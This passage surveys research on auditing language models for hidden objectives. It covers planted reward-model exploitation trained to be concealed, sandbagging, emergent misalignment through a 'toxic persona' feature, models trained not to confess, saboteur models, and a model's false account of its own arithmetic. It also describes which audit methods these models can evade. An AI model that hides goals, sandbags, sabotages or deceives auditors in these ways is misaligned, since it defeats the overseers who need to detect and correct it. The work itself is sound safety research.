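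In a stricter test, the researchers split Sonnet's average activation for a concept, such as a sport or a country, into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it between concepts brought the new concept into Sonnet's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from reactivating the lens directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero. So most of Sonnet's representation of a concept contributes almost nothing to naming it.

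Gurnee and colleagues compare the reportable part to the global workspace, from the neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. They take no position on whether Sonnet has experiences, and note that a transformer has no counterpart to the brain's feedback loops.

In the most useful experiment for anyone who wants to ask a model about itself, Sonnet was given the same passage with two different tasks. When Sonnet was asked to continue the story, which was set in the past, it chose words in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. Sonnet was also asked when the events took place, and this time "past" appeared in the lens while Sonnet was still reading. It used the tense both times, but represented it in a form it could name only when the question called for that.

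Haiku's account of its sum may have failed for a similar reason, though steps in a calculation aren't always hidden. When the researchers told Sonnet to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". The basic lens can find only concepts with one-token names, like these. "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" has no such name, so the lens would probably miss it even if Haiku could describe it.

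## Finding the hidden objective of a language model

Haiku's false account of how it adds suggests that an auditor can't learn a model's purpose just by asking it. Any answer is also hard to check, because nobody knows what goal, if any, an ordinary language model has picked up in training. Researchers avoid this problem by planting an objective in a model and asking people who haven't been told the objective to find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

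An auditor may conclude from such a search that a topic featured heavily in the model's training, that a certain feature drives some behaviour, or that the model pursues a goal. Each conclusion needs different evidence. A model may represent cakes in great detail without recommending them, and a model that recommends cake whenever food comes up may only have a habit. A goal should also explain behaviour that training never directly rewarded.

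### A model trained to please its graders

Developers train assistants partly with a reward model, a second network that scores replies in place of human raters. If the reward model scores some kinds of reply too highly, the assistant can learn to exploit the error. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to do this for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

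The researchers made up 52 biases and trained the model on documents that presented them as findings about reward models. One supposed bias was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. It had only read about the other five. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its objective when questioned.

The model also exploited reward-model biases it had only read about. An objective of doing whatever reward models score highly would explain this, but forty-seven separate habits wouldn't. This is good evidence that the model has a goal, in a modest sense, and it comes from behaviour alone.

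Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three of them could examine its activations and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send messages to the model, and failed. Four teams is a very small sample. The fourth team also lacked both the activations and the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more.

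One successful method used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An auditor starts with a prompt that gets a suspicious reply, such as a recipe with chocolate where it doesn't belong, and lists the features active on it. The auditor then reads the texts that activate those features most. If these texts are about the biases of reward models, the auditor can hypothesize that the model exploits those biases. Searching the training data for similar texts finds the documents that describe the biases, and new prompts can then test the hypothesis.

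This method depended heavily on how Marks and colleagues had trained the model to have the objective. The model was trained on descriptions of the biases, so a feature that responded to those descriptions could nearly reveal the objective. A model that learned a similar objective from rewards alone might have no such feature. The feature alone shows only that the model had learned about the biases, which a model could do without acting on them. The feature is more suspicious if it is active while the model writes a recipe, a task that has nothing to do with reward models.

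In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. In one run, an agent's interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model. A single agent found the full objective in only 13% of attempts and tended to stick to an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to success. It had also developed the agents on this task, so they might do worse on a new one.

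In another game, the planted behaviour was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. The auditors didn't use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. The researchers tried SAEs themselves, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that in one sandbagging model, a feature for admitting that an answer may be wrong was more active on tests than in ordinary chats. The gap was smaller once a password had unlocked the model's full ability. But a model that struggled with the tests without sandbagging might show a similar gap, and the researchers remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped the auditors.

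### Reading the subject of training from unrelated text

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the suspect training can compare the two versions, a method called model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this without using any text on the subject of the training. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the activations h halfway through the network. For each of the first five token positions j, they computed the average difference

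δⱼ = average of (hⱼ, fine-tuned − hⱼ, original).

They interpreted this vector in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt made of repeated words, which the model would naturally continue by naming whatever the vector represents. Second, they used the vector to steer the model while it answered everyday requests. In a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the first method produced words such as "Culinary", and steering made the model respond to a request for a joke with baking instructions.

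The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each had learned, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the broad subject, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

| What the agent could use | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
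| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Up to 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

So the differences were far more useful than extra questions, but even the best agent found the details for fewer than a third of the models. An auditor who discovers that a model learned about baking, for example, still has to find out whether its baking advice is good.

The traces are probably a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by preparing for baking at all times. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the original model's and leaving every other direction alone:

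h′ = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

and I is the identity matrix. For example, if δ points along the first axis, the original activation is (1, 3) and the fine-tuned one is (5, 2), the result is (1, 2). In all three models tested, this made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents. In two of them, it also made the model better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the bias is useful only for the narrow subject. The third model had changed so much that replacing almost any direction disrupted it.

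Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent averaged above grade 2. Fine-tuning for general chat, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method therefore works best when the training covered a single subject, and companies seldom train their main models that way.

In one case that is harder to classify, a model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning. Its activation differences produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The method revealed a preference that didn't appear in the training text, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know than the subject of the data. However, there was only one such model, and the result doesn't show that it would act on its preference consistently.

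### The toxic persona

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far beyond that task. For instance, models fine-tuned to write insecure code start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

They fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. One copy trained on bad car maintenance advice answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on good advice behaved normally.

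The researchers then used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 prompts that might elicit bad behaviour, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They steered GPT-4o with each one and selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

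The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in text like GPT-4o's training data, and to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) that ask the model to play a role. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, often in the style of a comic-book villain, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed their bad behaviour. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

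The researchers chose the features for their effect on GPT-4o, so it isn't surprising that these features could steer it. It is more informative that the same features also steered copies fine-tuned on quite different subjects. The rise in the toxic persona feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. These results support the claim that the feature drives the behaviour.

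The toxic persona feature isn't the only cause, however. Steering with it increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mixture of bad behaviours in any of the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, including unpleasant ones. An unpleasant character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on bad advice and also makes the model adopt the character's other habits. There is some support for this in OpenAI's reasoning models, whose written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" after the researchers rewarded them for incorrect answers.

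Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such features in four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories of villains and domination. This fits the proposed origin, but linking a feature to a document doesn't prove that the document helped create the feature. Training a model without such stories would be a more direct test.

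The feature can also give an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the usual test still showed no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature's activation also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model gave no misaligned answers on the same test but was more deceptive in others.

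Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case to audit. They knew the bad behaviour and had prompts that produced it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, so an auditor might have noticed them by reading the labels. But choosing among the features required steering, and measuring the effect of steering required a test for the bad behaviour.

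A persona isn't a goal either. A model playing a villain might suggest robbing a bank because that is what such a character would say. It would be evidence of a goal if the model pushed different conversations towards the same outcome, even when acting like a villain didn't help. About 120 examples of secure code were also enough to suppress nearly all the misalignment in a copy trained on insecure code, which doesn't suggest a deeply rooted objective.

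### What training changed in reasoning and multimodal models

Comparing versions of a model can also show how training produced a useful ability. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, kept the change small enough to study. A LoRA is a small set of trained weights added to a model's frozen ones. In their version, the change to each weight matrix W is built from just two vectors, a and b, so for an input x the matrix's output becomes

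Wx + (a · x)b.

The number a · x measures how strongly the change acts on each token, so it can be read like a neuron's activation. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct had only 448 of these numbers per token. The LoRA had less than 0.03% as many trainable weights as the full model, but it recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three reasoning tests.

The numbers were about as easy to interpret as ordinary neurons, and they responded more often to answers, mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning. But there is only weak evidence that each direction does what its label implies. Steering had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal activation, and then it mostly made the model write "Wait" and go back over its work. Ward and colleagues call these results inconclusive. Removing all the changes to the MLP layers did far more damage than removing those to attention,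 which shows that most of the useful change was in the MLP layers.

Hu, Ward and colleagues found the same pattern in the smaller pair of models in which they traced the tendency to write "wait". A hybrid with the reasoning model's attention and the original model's MLP layers showed little sign of reasoning. Adding their transcoders, which imitate the change in the MLP layers, restored the long answers and typically 50% to 90% of the gain in accuracy. The transcoders' features can restore the ability, so they are better evidence of what training changed than a count of labels is.

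Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, studied language models that had learned to answer questions about pictures. They started with an SAE for the original language model and trained it further on the new model's activations. They then looked for features active on questions about pictures whose directions had turned the most. To find features related to position, they kept those that were active more often on questions about where things are than on general questions. They also replaced the questions with neutral ones and discarded features that stopped being active, since these might have been responding to words such as "left" instead of to the picture.

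Removing one feature at a time from the text tokens lowered accuracy on matching spatial questions by 6% to 31%, but changed accuracy on general questions about pictures by at most 1.5%. The general questions are a useful control because damage to the whole model would have lowered accuracy on both. But the researchers tested each feature on pictures chosen because they activated it strongly, so the drops probably overstate its importance for spatial questions in general. The results support narrow claims about what single features do, but don't show what else training on pictures changed.

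### Internal tools against questioning

*AuditBench* compares auditing methods across many planted behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built it from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, by one of two methods. The stronger, KTO, explicitly penalised confessions.

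The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
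| Having the model write the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools need no access to the model's activations. Without the helper, which wrote dozens of varied prompts at a time, they were no better than ordinary chat. Steering towards honesty needs access to the activations and worsened the results, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

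The five tools that used activations helped only with the easiest models. For models trained on documents and with the weaker method of training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations and with the same method. With the stronger method, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit for any group of models.

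SAE features did help in one case. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever it discussed specific laws, and the agent found this in only 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 when it had features for AI governance and criticism of government to follow up, and in 15 with two of the tools that used only prompts. In another case, the hidden behaviour was to write code that passed the known tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a useful clue, but the agents went on asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

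Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can produce good evidence, but the agent may still ignore it, be distracted by noise or fail to form the right hypothesis from it. The gap may narrow as agents improve.

The comparison also put SAEs at some disadvantage. The agent could give the helper a hint about what to look for, but the SAE tool always returned features from the same 50 general prompts, so it could easily miss a feature that is active only in discussions of Russian policy. Marks and colleagues' teams, by contrast, could start from any reply that looked odd. The SAE came from the original Llama, so it may not have had a feature for something a model learned later. *AuditBench* is good evidence that these tools add little for this agent, but weaker evidence about what a skilled person could do with them.

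### Planted objectives and natural ones

Researchers cannot directly compare planted objectives with natural ones, because the natural ones are unknown. They can instead plant the same behaviour in more and less realistic ways. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) did this with three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

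They used seven training methods to plant each behaviour. In six, they took the usual approach of training a finished model further. In the seventh, they rebuilt one stage of the model's original training with data that encouraged the behaviour, which is closer to how a company might accidentally create an unwanted behaviour. They adjusted the training so that the models for a given behaviour showed it about equally often. Otherwise, the easiest behaviour to detect might be the one that occurred most often.

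How easily four interpretability methods found the behaviour still varied a great deal. The more realistic training often made the models harder to interpret. The behaviour was often even harder to find in a second model trained to imitate the first one's conversations, though the second model showed it about as often. But no training method consistently made behaviours easiest to find across different behaviours and models, so an auditor can't apply a fixed correction, such as halving every success rate. Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results because they found so little signal. Their models had only about a billion parameters, and results may differ for larger ones.

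These findings weaken the case for using success on a planted objective to predict later success. *AuditBench* weakens it further, because it found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations, and the training that planted the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' game began with documents. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that earlier work did too little to measure whether such models are realistic. It checks past studies for five measurements, including general chat ability and how natural the activations are, and finds only one in Marks and colleagues' study, the rate of the planted behaviour.

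A clean result can also reflect an easy test. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes two models, each with three planted objectives, one of which was to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. An SAE trained on the differences from reference models found features whose strongest examples named the dessert. When the researchers suppressed the features for all the objectives, the planted behaviour went from appearing in every test reply to appearing in none, which is strong evidence that the features drive the behaviour. But the researchers ranked features by comparing prompts that triggered the objective with prompts that didn't, and they collected activations from the model's own replies. Those replies already advertised the mousse, so anyone who read them could have found the objective without an SAE.

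### Audits before release

Developers describe their audit findings in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The card for Claude 4 describes a "spiritual bliss" state that the model tends to drift into. Anthropic credits the discovery of such behaviours to an agent that tests a model in hundreds of conversations, so the finding came from the model's writing rather than its features. In a separate test, the same agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many worrying transcripts to identify them.

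In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's audit on models they had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag either of two harmless models. This is encouraging for the audit as a whole, but the test covered only five models and didn't measure how much any one tool contributed. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide what they did, unlike Marks and colleagues' model. An audit that relied on conversation might do much worse against a model that concealed its aims, and evidence from features would be most valuable in that case.
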